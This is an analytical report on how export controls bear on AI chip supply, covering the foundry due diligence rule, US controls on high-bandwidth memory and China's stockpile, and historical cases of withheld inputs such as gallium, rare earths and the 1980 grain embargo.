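The United States also uses the packaging stage to enforce its export controls. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, although US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. A Chinese design company, Sophgo, had reportedly ordered the processor. BIS responded in January 2025 with a regulation known as the foundry due diligence rule.

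Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a data-centre accelerator and needs a licence. A foundry, meaning a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- BIS has approved or authorised the company that designed the chip.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
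- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the work and makes the same attestation.

Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has 54 billion transistors, so the limit is well below a modern accelerator's count. For packages without HBM, the limit that approved packaging companies can attest to rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. These are the terms of the original rule, and BIS rewrote many of its AI chip provisions in November 2026.

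BIS relies on packaging companies because a foundry may not know what its customer will do with a chip. Suppose a designer orders a chip with 12 billion transistors, which looks harmless, and has another company join three of them in one package. The finished package has 36 billion transistors, but only the company that assembles it can be sure of that. That company also knows whether the package contains HBM. Before the rule, a customer could have a foundry send its chips to a packaging company that had no reason to report to BIS.

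The attestation is useful only if BIS can punish a company for a false one, or remove it from the approved list so that it loses a lot of business. That depends on BIS's legal reach, whether packaging lines are full or idle. But a shortage makes the rule more of a burden on honest customers. A small designer without BIS approval has to find space at an approved packaging company, and in 2026 many of those companies had little to spare. More capacity would make the rule easier to comply with but no easier to evade.

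The rule does nothing about chips that SMIC makes and a Chinese company packages. It controls what allied fabs make for Chinese designers, and the Sophgo case suggests that this control was worthwhile. An approved company could still make a mistake or lie, so BIS also needs to check some of the packages.

### What more packaging changed

The new packaging lines let manufacturers make many more accelerators, but mostly for customers who had reserved early. According to TrendForce, Nvidia secured packaging, processor wafers, memory and other materials ahead of its rivals, while component delays held back Google. By 2026 processor wafers and HBM were also short, so adding a packaging line raises output only if their supply keeps up.

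Very little changed for Chinese designers. A new CoWoS line in Taiwan doesn't help Huawei, because TSMC can't package Huawei's accelerators without a licence, however much spare capacity it has. Prices fit this account. A B300 server became several times as expensive in China during 2026, while TSMC was adding packaging capacity as fast as it could.

Licensed sales of finished accelerators are an exception. With ample packaging, Nvidia could more easily certify that H200 sales to China delay no American orders. More H200s could then reach China if both governments allowed the trade to resume.

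If demand fell in 2028 just as the new plants reached full production, for example, the glut would also give packaging companies a reason to lobby for permission to serve Chinese customers. The companies that took TSMC's overflow would probably lose work first, because TSMC could take it back.

Nvidia couldn't get enough advanced packaging in 2023 because it had so many processors and so much memory to package. Huawei had far less of either, and Chinese companies could do its packaging. Nvidia's shortage therefore didn't give the United States special leverage over China, and TSMC's expansion didn't reduce US leverage.

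## High-bandwidth memory: scarce and controlled by allies

Huawei can have its accelerators packaged in China, but Chinese factories make only a fraction of the HBM it wants. Buyers elsewhere are short of HBM too, so China's difficulty could come from the worldwide shortage, allied control, or both. One way to tell is to work out what China would gain if HBM became plentiful.

### Why so few companies make it

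An HBM stack consists of eight or more memory chips, or dies, on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. The manufacturer etches deep holes through each memory wafer and fills them with copper to make vertical connections. It then grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, cuts out the dies, stacks them and joins each to the next with tiny solder bumps.

One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer works with probability q, and failures are independent, a stack of n layers works with probability qⁿ. About 72% of eight-layer stacks work when q is 96%, but only 25% work when q is 84%.

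EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) reports similar yields, or shares of working product, of about 70% for SK Hynix and 20% to 30% for the Chinese memory maker CXMT. It does not give a source for the figures. HBM3E is the generation of HBM in Nvidia's B300. Some losses also occur before stacking, so the formula only illustrates how a modestly lower yield in each layer leads to a much lower yield for the stack. At the reported yields, CXMT needs between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each good stack.

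SK Hynix made the first HBM in 2013, after developing it with AMD, and began high-volume production in 2015. In February 2026, AI Frontiers described CXMT's HBM as comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016. CXMT sent HBM3E samples to two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, in October.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of the wafers that go into HBM, according to AI Frontiers. Their share of working stacks is probably higher. If Chinese companies processed the other 3% of wafers at a 25% yield, and the three leaders achieved a 70% yield, the leaders would make about 99% of usable HBM.

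### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced US controls on separate HBM stacks. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but sellers had until December 31 to comply with the HBM provisions. BIS justified these provisions on the grounds that advanced AI could aid military planning, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance, reasons that do not depend on how much HBM is available.

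The rule covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack, which includes every kind of HBM then in production. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that sellers need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. BIS presumes denial, but it presumes approval if neither the company nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. A licence exception allows some shipments of less advanced HBM to American and allied companies operating there.

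The US law firm Thompson Hine notes that the foreign direct product rule extends these controls to foreign-made HBM, most of which is South Korean. The December 2024 regulation also contains a presumption, written for controls on chip-making equipment, that any integrated circuit has passed through at least one relevant US machine. If that is true of HBM, a South Korean company would have to replace its American tools to escape the control, and moving production to a third country would not be enough.

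### How much HBM did China stockpile?

The US government had signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile HBM. Published figures for the stockpile range from 7 million to 13 million stacks, mostly because they cover different things.

| Stacks | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| **7 million** | Samsung stacks bought in the month before sellers had to comply |
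| **6 million** | Samsung stacks that Huawei and Baidu had bought earlier |
| **13 million** | Both of these together |
| **10.4 million** | Huawei's part of the total, if it received 80% |

The first two figures come from AI Frontiers. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's production uses the total of 13 million and assumes the 80% share. Elsewhere, Epoch AI refers to "more than 10 million" stacks, which is consistent with that total.

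Estimates of how many accelerators the stockpile could supply also differ. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators if none failed in packaging. That is the figure AI Frontiers gives. With Huawei's 10.4 million stacks and a packaging yield of 80%, the number is

10.4 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 1.04 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had used this memory to make about 300,000 older Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. At the same packaging yield, those chips would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use all of them in 2026.

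The leftover stacks are also of limited use. They belong to an older generation, HBM2E, and hold 16 gigabytes each. Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes.

### Is memory what limits Huawei?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, fewer than a quarter of which will contain newly acquired HBM.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
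|---|---|---|
| **Ascend 950PR** | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| **Ascend 910C** | The stockpile, supplemented by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| **Ascend 950DT** | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| **Ascend 950DT** | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

This breakdown can't prove that memory is the stage that limits production, because Epoch AI calculated the total by adding up memory supplies. The total matches what Huawei itself expected, according to the Wall Street Journal, but a shortage of processors could have produced the same number.

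The design of the accelerators is better evidence. The 950PR and the 950DT have the same processor dies, but the 950PR can read only 1.6 terabytes of memory per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei markets the 950PR for processing a user's request, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. Making some 950PRs would be sensible even if HBM were plentiful, but they would probably not be half of Huawei's output if it had HBM to spare.

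Estimates of Chinese HBM production vary widely. AI Frontiers expected about 7 million "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each at a 70% packaging yield. That calculation works only if "dies" means finished stacks, since 7 million individual dies would make fewer than 900,000 eight-die stacks. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators, with four stacks each, would require about 1.2 million stacks if 80% survive packaging.

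Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and AI Frontiers' estimates comes from timing. Epoch AI treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end levels and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. Without those adjustments, its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be four times as high. Adding the HBM that goes to other Chinese designers would bring total production to about 6 million stacks, not far below AI Frontiers' figure.

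Even the lower estimate may be too high for 2026. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

Production should grow quickly from this small base. Epoch AI cites forecasts by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. On those forecasts, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get domestically in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's accelerators are also improving faster than Huawei's, so Epoch AI still estimates that the computing power Huawei produces with Chinese-made HBM will be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

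### What Chinese buyers pay

In September, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported large increases in the price of Huawei's accelerators.

| Accelerator | Earlier price | September 2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| **Ascend 950DT** | 20% to 50% increase in two months | more than 250,000 yuan |
| **Ascend 950PR** | about 60,000 yuan in January | more than 80,000 yuan |
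| **Ascend 910C** | about 90,000 yuan in January | more than 110,000 yuan |

The figures come from anonymous sources, who said Cambricon had also raised the price of its next accelerator by 20% to 30%. Cambricon responded that it had not announced a price increase, according to *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

HBM costs can't explain all of these increases. The 950PR apparently contains no HBM, yet its price rose by a third. Ordinary memory was also getting much more expensive, and Jiemian's *Huawei, Xiaomi and Honor raise smartphone prices as memory costs surge* cites a 340% rise in DRAM contract prices in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Strong demand for computing power would raise accelerator prices too. The increases are consistent with limited HBM supply, but they don't show how much it contributed.

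Reuters reported a price of 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, far more than the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed. If Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000 outside China, it offers 6.3 times as much peak computing speed per dollar as the 950DT at the reported price, up from 3.4 times at Epoch AI's assumed price.

### How much of the price comes from the control?

One HBM3E stack costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, according to *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026). We would need to know what buyers outside China pay to split this into a normal price, a premium due to the shortage and a premium due to export controls. HBM makers negotiate contracts privately, so we can only estimate the split roughly.

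Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte, which it calls very conservative. At that rate, a 36-gigabyte stack like those in the B300 would cost $540, a reasonable guess at the price if supply were ample.

Nvidia's prices give some idea of how much the shortage has raised the price of HBM. Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, report that rising memory costs will make many Nvidia servers more than 15% more expensive from early 2027. A 15% increase on a $620,000 B300 server is $93,000. The server has 64 HBM stacks, so if HBM caused the whole increase, the price of each stack would have risen by about $1,450, to about $2,000. The actual price is probably lower, because the server also contains a lot of ordinary memory, which would account for some of the increase.

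The table splits the $4,000 for three possible world prices.

| World price | Normal price | Shortage premium | Control premium | Control's share of Chinese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$540** | $540 | $0 | $3,460 | 87% |
| **$1,300** | $540 | $760 | $2,700 | 68% |
| **$2,000** | $540 | $1,460 | $2,000 | 50% |

If HBM costs m times as much in China as elsewhere, the export control accounts for 1 − 1/m of the Chinese price. Reuters' sources said that HBM in China typically costs "several times" what buyers elsewhere pay. If that means at least three times, the control accounts for at least two thirds of the price.

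The export control's share seems likely to be between one half and nine tenths, but even that range depends on a single quoted price in China. We also don't know the stack's capacity. If it holds 24 gigabytes instead of 36, the comparable world price is lower and the control's share is higher.

The rule was already in force when a stack cost several hundred dollars, so the rule alone doesn't explain why the price later rose. The most likely cause is that Huawei was running out of stockpiled memory just as Chinese demand for accelerators was growing. If so, the stockpile delayed much of the control's effect on prices by more than a year.

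HBM makes up about half of an AI chip's production cost, according to AI Frontiers, so expensive memory raises the accelerator's price. An accelerator with four stacks at $4,000 each contains $16,000 of HBM. In the middle row of the table, the export control accounts for $10,800 of that. The 950DT may be cheaper to make than this suggests, since Huawei says the chip uses proprietary HBM and has not disclosed who makes the memory.

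### What if there were too much HBM?

In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Howell (2026) warned that today's shortage could lead to overcapacity. A glut doesn't look close, since Micron said in June that it expected memory supply to stay tight beyond 2027. But suppose that in 2029 the three leading makers could produce a fifth more HBM than their customers wanted.

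If the rule remained in force, Huawei still couldn't order any of it, and its output would depend on Chinese-made HBM and smuggling, as it does now. Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes of memory for Rubin Ultra, an accelerator it originally planned with a terabyte, and in a glut it could afford to restore the original amount. The end of the shortage would then widen the gap between American and Chinese hardware.

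China would gain something indirectly. Memory makers would probably shift production back to ordinary DRAM, which would make the 950PR and other server parts cheaper. Licensed H200 sales could also become easier, as they would if packaging were ample, and finished accelerators can bring a lot of HBM into China. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong contain about 85 million gigabytes of HBM, nearly four times as much as in the 240,000 Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026.

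If the rule lapsed, Huawei would gain much more, even without more processors. Since the 950PR and 950DT use the same processor dies, Huawei could have built this year's 750,000 950PRs as 950DTs. That would have taken 3 million HBM stacks, costing about $1.6 billion at $15 per gigabyte. The total memory bandwidth of Huawei's 2026 output would have been almost half again as high, with the same peak computing speed. This assumes that Chinese companies could have packaged the additional HBM.

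A shortage would do little to prevent this. Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, most of them with eight stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM. World output is therefore around 90 million stacks, and Huawei's extra 3 million would be about 3% of that. Chinese companies that now pay $4,000 for a stack could outbid most other customers, though existing contracts might make them wait. In a glut, they would get the memory sooner and at a lower price.

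Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei obtained additional HBM equal to ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would rise from just under 1 million to about 11 million "H100-equivalents", a measure of computing power based on Nvidia's 2022 accelerator. That would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI made the calculation for smuggled HBM, but it applies equally to legal imports. Huawei would also need more processors to make that many accelerators, and the calculation ignores any limit on processors or packaging, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

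Even a temporary lapse in export controls could have lasting effects. If Samsung had large stocks of unsold HBM, suspending the controls for a few months, perhaps as a concession in trade talks, could let Huawei buy enough to last for years. In the last month before the 2024 deadline, Chinese companies bought 7 million stacks, about as many as the whole world now makes in a month, though today's stacks hold more. Samsung could hardly repeat that sale in the current market without breaking its contracts.

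### Would more HBM leak out?

Unsold stock is easier to divert than stock that a customer is waiting for. A glut would also make smuggling more profitable. If the world price fell from $1,300 to $540 and the Chinese price stayed at $4,000, the gap would grow from $2,700 to $3,460. Larger shipments would then push the Chinese price down.

This is a good reason to expect more leakage, but scarcity probably doesn't limit it now. The 80,000 accelerators that Epoch AI attributes to HBM smuggled in 2026 need only about 320,000 working stacks, or less than 0.5% of world output. Resellers can already earn a large margin on such a small amount. The main constraints on them must be the risk of getting caught and sellers' checks on their customers. Those checks could weaken in a glut, because a salesperson with unsold stock has less reason to question an order.

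If leaks tripled as a result, Huawei could make 160,000 more 950DTs, a substantial increase of 50% over the 320,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. But each 950DT has about half the peak speed of an H100, so the increase would be 80,000 H100-equivalents in a year when Nvidia ships about 23 million. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, and the true amount could be several times higher or lower.

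Better enforcement would be more reliable than hoping the shortage lasts. AI Frontiers recommends rewards for whistleblowers and a BIS budget of $303 million, a 60% increase. BIS would need time to hire and train investigators, so it would have to start before HBM makers had much unsold stock.

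## Plentiful inputs held in one jurisdiction

HBM is scarce worldwide and under allied control, which makes it hard to tell how much of China's difficulty comes from each. Inputs that were plentiful when a government withheld them are a cleaner test of control, because a shortage can't explain the outcome. The table lists six such cases, plus the rare earth dispute of 2010, when supply outside China was already tightening. The idea behind the allied share applies to any government that imposes a control, including China's.

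| Input and year | Controlling government | Its share of supply | World supply beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip design software, 2025** | United States | Over 70% of the Chinese market | Cannot run short |
| **Gallium, from 2023** | China | 99% of primary production | Ample, with idle plants |
| **Rare earths, 2010** | China | About 97% of mining | Tightening outside China |
| **Rare earths, 2025** | China | Over 90% of refining | Ample |
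| **Chip-making chemicals, 2019** | Japan | Roughly 70% to 90% of world output | Ample |
| **Basic car chips, 2025** | China | About 70% of one company's packaging | Ample |
| **Grain, 1980** | United States | Roughly half of world exports | Ample |

### Chip design software

Chip design software can't run short because copies cost almost nothing to make. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, dominate the business along with Siemens of Germany, whose design software division is largely based in the United States. Together the three hold more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to a Xinhua figure cited by Verdict, a business technology publication.

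A US letter of May 23, 2025 restricted sales to China by Siemens's industrial software business, according to its head in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025). Synopsys (2025) received a similar letter on May 29 and suspended its financial forecasts the same day. It reportedly told staff in China to halt sales and services. BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, 40 days after the Siemens letter.

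The United States imposed its curbs on design software, ethane and jet engines in response to a dispute over Chinese rare earths. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) explains that US officials thought Beijing was delaying rare earth approvals, contrary to the spirit of a truce the two sides had reached in Geneva. After talks in London, the two governments agreed that the United States would lift the curbs and China would approve rare earth exports, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

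Chinese chip designers probably lost little in those 40 days, though nobody has measured the loss. Most could keep running software they had already installed, but without support, updates or new licences. A ban lasting years would have been far worse. Asia Times quotes a commentator who says that most Chinese designers know only foreign software. She adds that SMIC had failed to give Chinese developers of chip design software the process design kits they need, which are files that describe a chip manufacturer's production process so that a program can model it.

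The ban was also expensive for the sellers. In the earlier example of a slack market, allied firms lost sales that no other customer replaced. Software is the extreme case, because a company saves almost nothing by not selling a copy. China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's. In September 2025, Synopsys partly blamed the restrictions for disappointing results.

Since the United States offered three concessions at once, we can't say how much the software was worth to Beijing. The ban also helped restore access to something American companies had been able to buy freely until that April. Still, China gave up part of its own leverage to end controls on goods that were not scarce worldwide, including the design software.

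### Gallium

Gallium is a metal used in radar, lasers, communications chips and, increasingly, the power electronics of data centres. It has no deposits of its own, so refineries recover it from ores mined for aluminium or zinc. Akimitsu argues that China's dominance therefore comes from processing and not from geology. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016.

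The gallium market has far too much capacity, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), an annual summary for the US Geological Survey. China produced about 900 tonnes in 2025 and could have produced 1,600. Its idle capacity was about 37 times the 19 tonnes that American companies used in a year. But the only primary producers outside China, in Japan and Russia, made 9 tonnes between them.

China began requiring export licences in August 2023 and approved most of the early applications. On December 3, 2024, it banned sales to the United States, shortly after Washington tightened its chip controls. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Three days before the suspension was due to end, the commerce ministry extended it to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Sales to American military users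 remain forbidden, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and sales to everyone else still require a licence.

In practice the suspension changed little for a year. Hart and Funaiole, in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, point out that the White House described the 2025 deal as a "de facto removal" of every control since 2023, while the Chinese order suspended only the ban. China's worldwide exports of unwrought gallium fell by 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by the spring of 2026. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers, received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States. China first approved a shipment of gallium metal to an American buyer around the time of the Trump–Xi meeting in November 2026, according to The News International's *China approves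 first US gallium shipment since 2023 amid truce* (2026). The shipment was less than a tonne, at most about 5% of annual American use.

China's export controls have pushed the price of gallium abroad well above the price at home. In February 2024, gallium cost $500 to $550 a kilogram in Rotterdam, according to Fastmarkets. That October it cost $420 in China, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). By April 2026 the price outside China had reached a record $1,850, while prices inside China held steady. If the Chinese price was still close to $420, foreign buyers were paying more than four times as much, and the premium from the controls made up about 77% of their price. This somewhat overstates the premium, because export limits also lower the Chinese price by keeping more gallium in the country.

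Hart and Funaiole describe this as a market with insufficient supply, which is true only for buyers outside China. China has 700 tonnes of idle capacity, and its export control created the shortage abroad. In this respect the control resembles the Arab production cut of 1973 more than the embargo that accompanied it, because buyers in Europe and Japan also paid the higher price.

#### Did the gallium control work?

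*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) argues that China's gallium export controls failed. Its main evidence is that American gallium consumption rose from 17.8 tonnes in 2023 to 18.7 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, the year of the ban. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, as Americans bought from Japan, Germany and Canada. Before the controls, China had supplied only about 5% of American imports of gallium arsenide wafers, so it had little direct control over wafers, the larger part of the trade.

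The origin of the replacement gallium weakens this argument. Germany no longer produces primary gallium, and Japan makes very little. Hart and Funaiole conclude that most of the metal reaching the United States was recovered from semiconductor manufacturing scrap, which began as Chinese gallium. Recyclers can't expand without more scrap, and Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, said in early 2026 that a scrap shortage was limiting growth. Kumar and Kotasthane's consumption figures also end before the price peaked.

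Both accounts are consistent with an export control that buyers could get around. China could stop direct sales to American buyers, but as long as some gallium reached manufacturers in other countries, Americans could buy what those manufacturers recovered. They paid more, but this hardly mattered because even at $1,850 a kilogram, a year's supply for the whole United States would cost only $35 million. According to Hart and Funaiole, a THAAD missile defence battery, which costs more than a billion dollars, needs about 77 kilograms of gallium, worth $142,000 at that price.

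A complete loss of supply would be more serious, as the earlier argument about inputs with small cost shares implies. Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* cites a US government estimate that a total Chinese ban on exports of gallium and germanium, a metal used in fibre optics and infrared lenses, could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. No loss that large seems to have occurred by the end of 2025.

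It is also hard to identify a concession that China won with gallium alone, because the same truce covered both gallium and rare earths. But restricting gallium sales to America costs China very little, since America's entire annual consumption is worth about $8 million at $420 a kilogram.

### Rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, hard drives and chip-making machines. In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's supply. That July it cut its export quota sharply, which worried buyers abroad. On September 7, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later, Japanese importers said Chinese shipments of rare earths had stopped.

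China denied ordering a stoppage, and Japanese customs data show no clear collapse in imports that autumn, so how much China withheld is still disputed. Japan released the captain on September 24, but this is weak evidence that the alleged cut-off worked, because it was only a few days old and Beijing was also applying other pressure, including arresting four Japanese employees of a construction company. Shipments returned to normal by about the end of November.

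The alarm lasted much longer. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) cites estimates that some rare earth prices rose tenfold. The Japanese government paid for recycling and for research into magnets that needed less of the scarcest metals, and it helped finance the Australian miner Lynas in 2011. Japan had been getting about 90% of its rare earths from China, and it took most of a decade to reduce that share to around 60%.

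### Rare earths in 2025 and 2026

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The seven included dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. Neither was in short supply beforehand. China granted licences slowly, and in May it exported about three quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier.

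The damage came quickly. Ford closed its Explorer factory in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. European parts makers reported that several production lines had shut down and that China had approved only about a quarter of their licence applications. Magnets make up very little of a car's cost, but carmakers kept small stocks and had designed their motors around particular magnets. Exports recovered over the summer, after the London talks.

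China expanded its export controls on October 9, ten days after the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule. The new measures added five rare earths to the controls. They also covered foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, much like the American foreign direct product rule. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later the two presidents met in South Korea and agreed to suspend the new Chinese measures and the Affiliates Rule for a year.

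These are the strongest results of any case here. In about seven months, a country that could withhold most of the supply of a plentiful input got the United States to remove one set of export controls and suspend another. Other pressures contributed, since both governments also wanted relief from tariffs. But American officials had long treated export controls as a security matter to keep out of trade negotiations, and the threat to rare earth supplies was the clearest reason that changed.

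China's suspension of its new rare earth controls was due to expire on November 10, 2026. The day before, its commerce ministry extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, and gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes this as part of a wider extension of the truce. The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on the same day as China's, so each government can still bring back its control if the other does.

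Only the October 2025 measures are suspended. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April licensing system for dysprosium, terbium and five other elements is still in force. China can therefore slow exports of the most important magnet metals at any time without announcing a new control.

### Chip chemicals from Japan, car chips from China

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Japanese companies made roughly 90% of the world's photoresist and fluorinated polyimide and 70% of its hydrogen fluoride. Tokyo cited security concerns, but most observers saw the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that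 ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

The memory chip market was in a slump at the time, and nobody was short of the chemicals. Japan shipped no hydrogen fluoride to South Korea that August, but Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, partly because they had stocks and partly because Japan soon approved some licences. South Korean companies learned to make more of their own hydrogen fluoride within about a year. The most advanced photoresist was harder to replace, and some of the additional supply came from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium.

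South Korea conceded nothing for more than three years. In March 2023 a new South Korean government, which wanted better relations with Japan for other reasons, announced that a South Korean foundation would compensate the labourers. Japan lifted the restrictions that month. By then Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers had lost business that didn't fully return. Japan's high share of supply gave it little leverage because it issued licences, South Korea had time to prepare, and one of the three materials turned out to be replaceable.

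The Nexperia dispute of 2025 was the opposite case, and it involved a product that looks much easier to replace. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple transistors and diodes that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. Several other companies make equivalents, but Nexperia sent about 70% of its output to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, fearing that its Chinese owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Dongguan plant. By late October, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico and cut production elsewhere in North America, and other carmakers warned that they had only weeks of supply. China began granting exemptions in November after the Trump–Xi deal, and the Dutch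 government suspended its order on November 19. The company's European and Chinese arms were still fighting over control in 2026.

Carmakers could have bought other companies' transistors, but they have to test and approve a replacement part before fitting it, which can take months. The elasticity of substitution was close to zero over one quarter and probably high over two years. China's leverage depended on the short-term difficulty of substitution and would have faded quickly if the ban had continued, but the Dutch government gave way first.

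### The grain embargo of 1980

The American grain embargo is the clearest failure. On January 4, 1980, President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union in response to its invasion of Afghanistan. He let through another 8 million tonnes that a 1975 agreement guaranteed. The United States was by far the largest grain exporter, with about half of world trade in grain, and had just brought in a record harvest.

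The Soviet Union made up most of the loss by buying elsewhere. Argentina refused to join the embargo and sold much of its crop to the Soviet Union at a higher price. Canada, Australia and the European Community had promised not to replace American grain, but their sales rose as well. Argentina's former customers then bought from the United States, the same reshuffling that had weakened the Arab oil embargo. Soviet forces stayed in Afghanistan. President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, largely because American farmers opposed it.

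A share of about half gave Washington far less leverage than China gets from its 99% share of gallium. American maize was also easy to replace, because Argentine maize feeds cattle just as well. The embargo also led the Soviet Union to spread its purchases among more suppliers. In July 1980 it signed a five-year agreement with Argentina, and American exporters never fully recovered their former share of the Soviet market.

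### Stockpiles, substitutes and new plants

A target can hold out for as long as its stocks last. If it keeps using an input at the same rate, then

cover in years = stocks ÷ (annual use − annual supply from elsewhere).

American gallium users held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025 and used 19 tonnes a year. With no other supply, they would run out in about 65 days. If recycling and other imports met 80% of their needs, the same stocks would last almost 11 months. A small outside supply therefore makes stocks last much longer, which is another reason controlling the last few per cent of supply matters so much.

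Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's worth of rare earths and magnets, so a repeat of April 2025 would not stop them immediately. The US government has also launched Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals. Hart and Funaiole warn that buying gallium now could make matters worse, since large purchases in a tight market would raise the price further. Stockpiles are best filled while the input is plentiful and nobody is withholding it.

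Whether an input can be replaced depends on its use. Silicon-germanium is replacing gallium arsenide in some transistors, but Schnebele finds no effective substitute in many defence applications. After 2010 Japanese companies worked on magnets with less dysprosium, and in 2016 Honda introduced a hybrid car motor that used none. Such changes take years, but once engineers make them, the supplier permanently loses part of its market.

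New plants are even slower. Metlen, a Greek aluminium company, plans to start producing gallium in 2027 and to reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). It has already sold a quarter of that annual output to an American technology company, which would cover about two thirds of current American consumption.

In *Washington's five-week rare earths funding surge*, McGuire (2026) counts seven government-backed deals worth more than $4 billion in mid-2026. Camba expects the main allied projects to reach planned capacity only by the early 2030s, with heavier elements such as dysprosium and terbium taking longest.

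### Is mineral leverage spent once a government uses it?

Camba argues that American leverage over chips should last longer than Chinese leverage over minerals. When China restricts a mineral, the price rises, foreign governments subsidise alternatives, and projects that were too expensive become worthwhile. The refining methods are decades old, and Western companies invented many of them. Once a country learns to refine a mineral such as dysprosium, it has solved the problem for good. The best chips keep improving, so a country that learns to make last year's accelerator is still behind.

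The gallium figures give this argument some support. If China's output stays the same, Metlen's 50 tonnes would reduce China's share of world production from 99% to about 94%. By Clayton and colleagues' measure, that one plant would remove roughly 40% of China's power over a small buyer such as the United States, which accounts for about 2% of the world market. By this reckoning, China has already set in motion the loss of a good part of its leverage over American gallium users.

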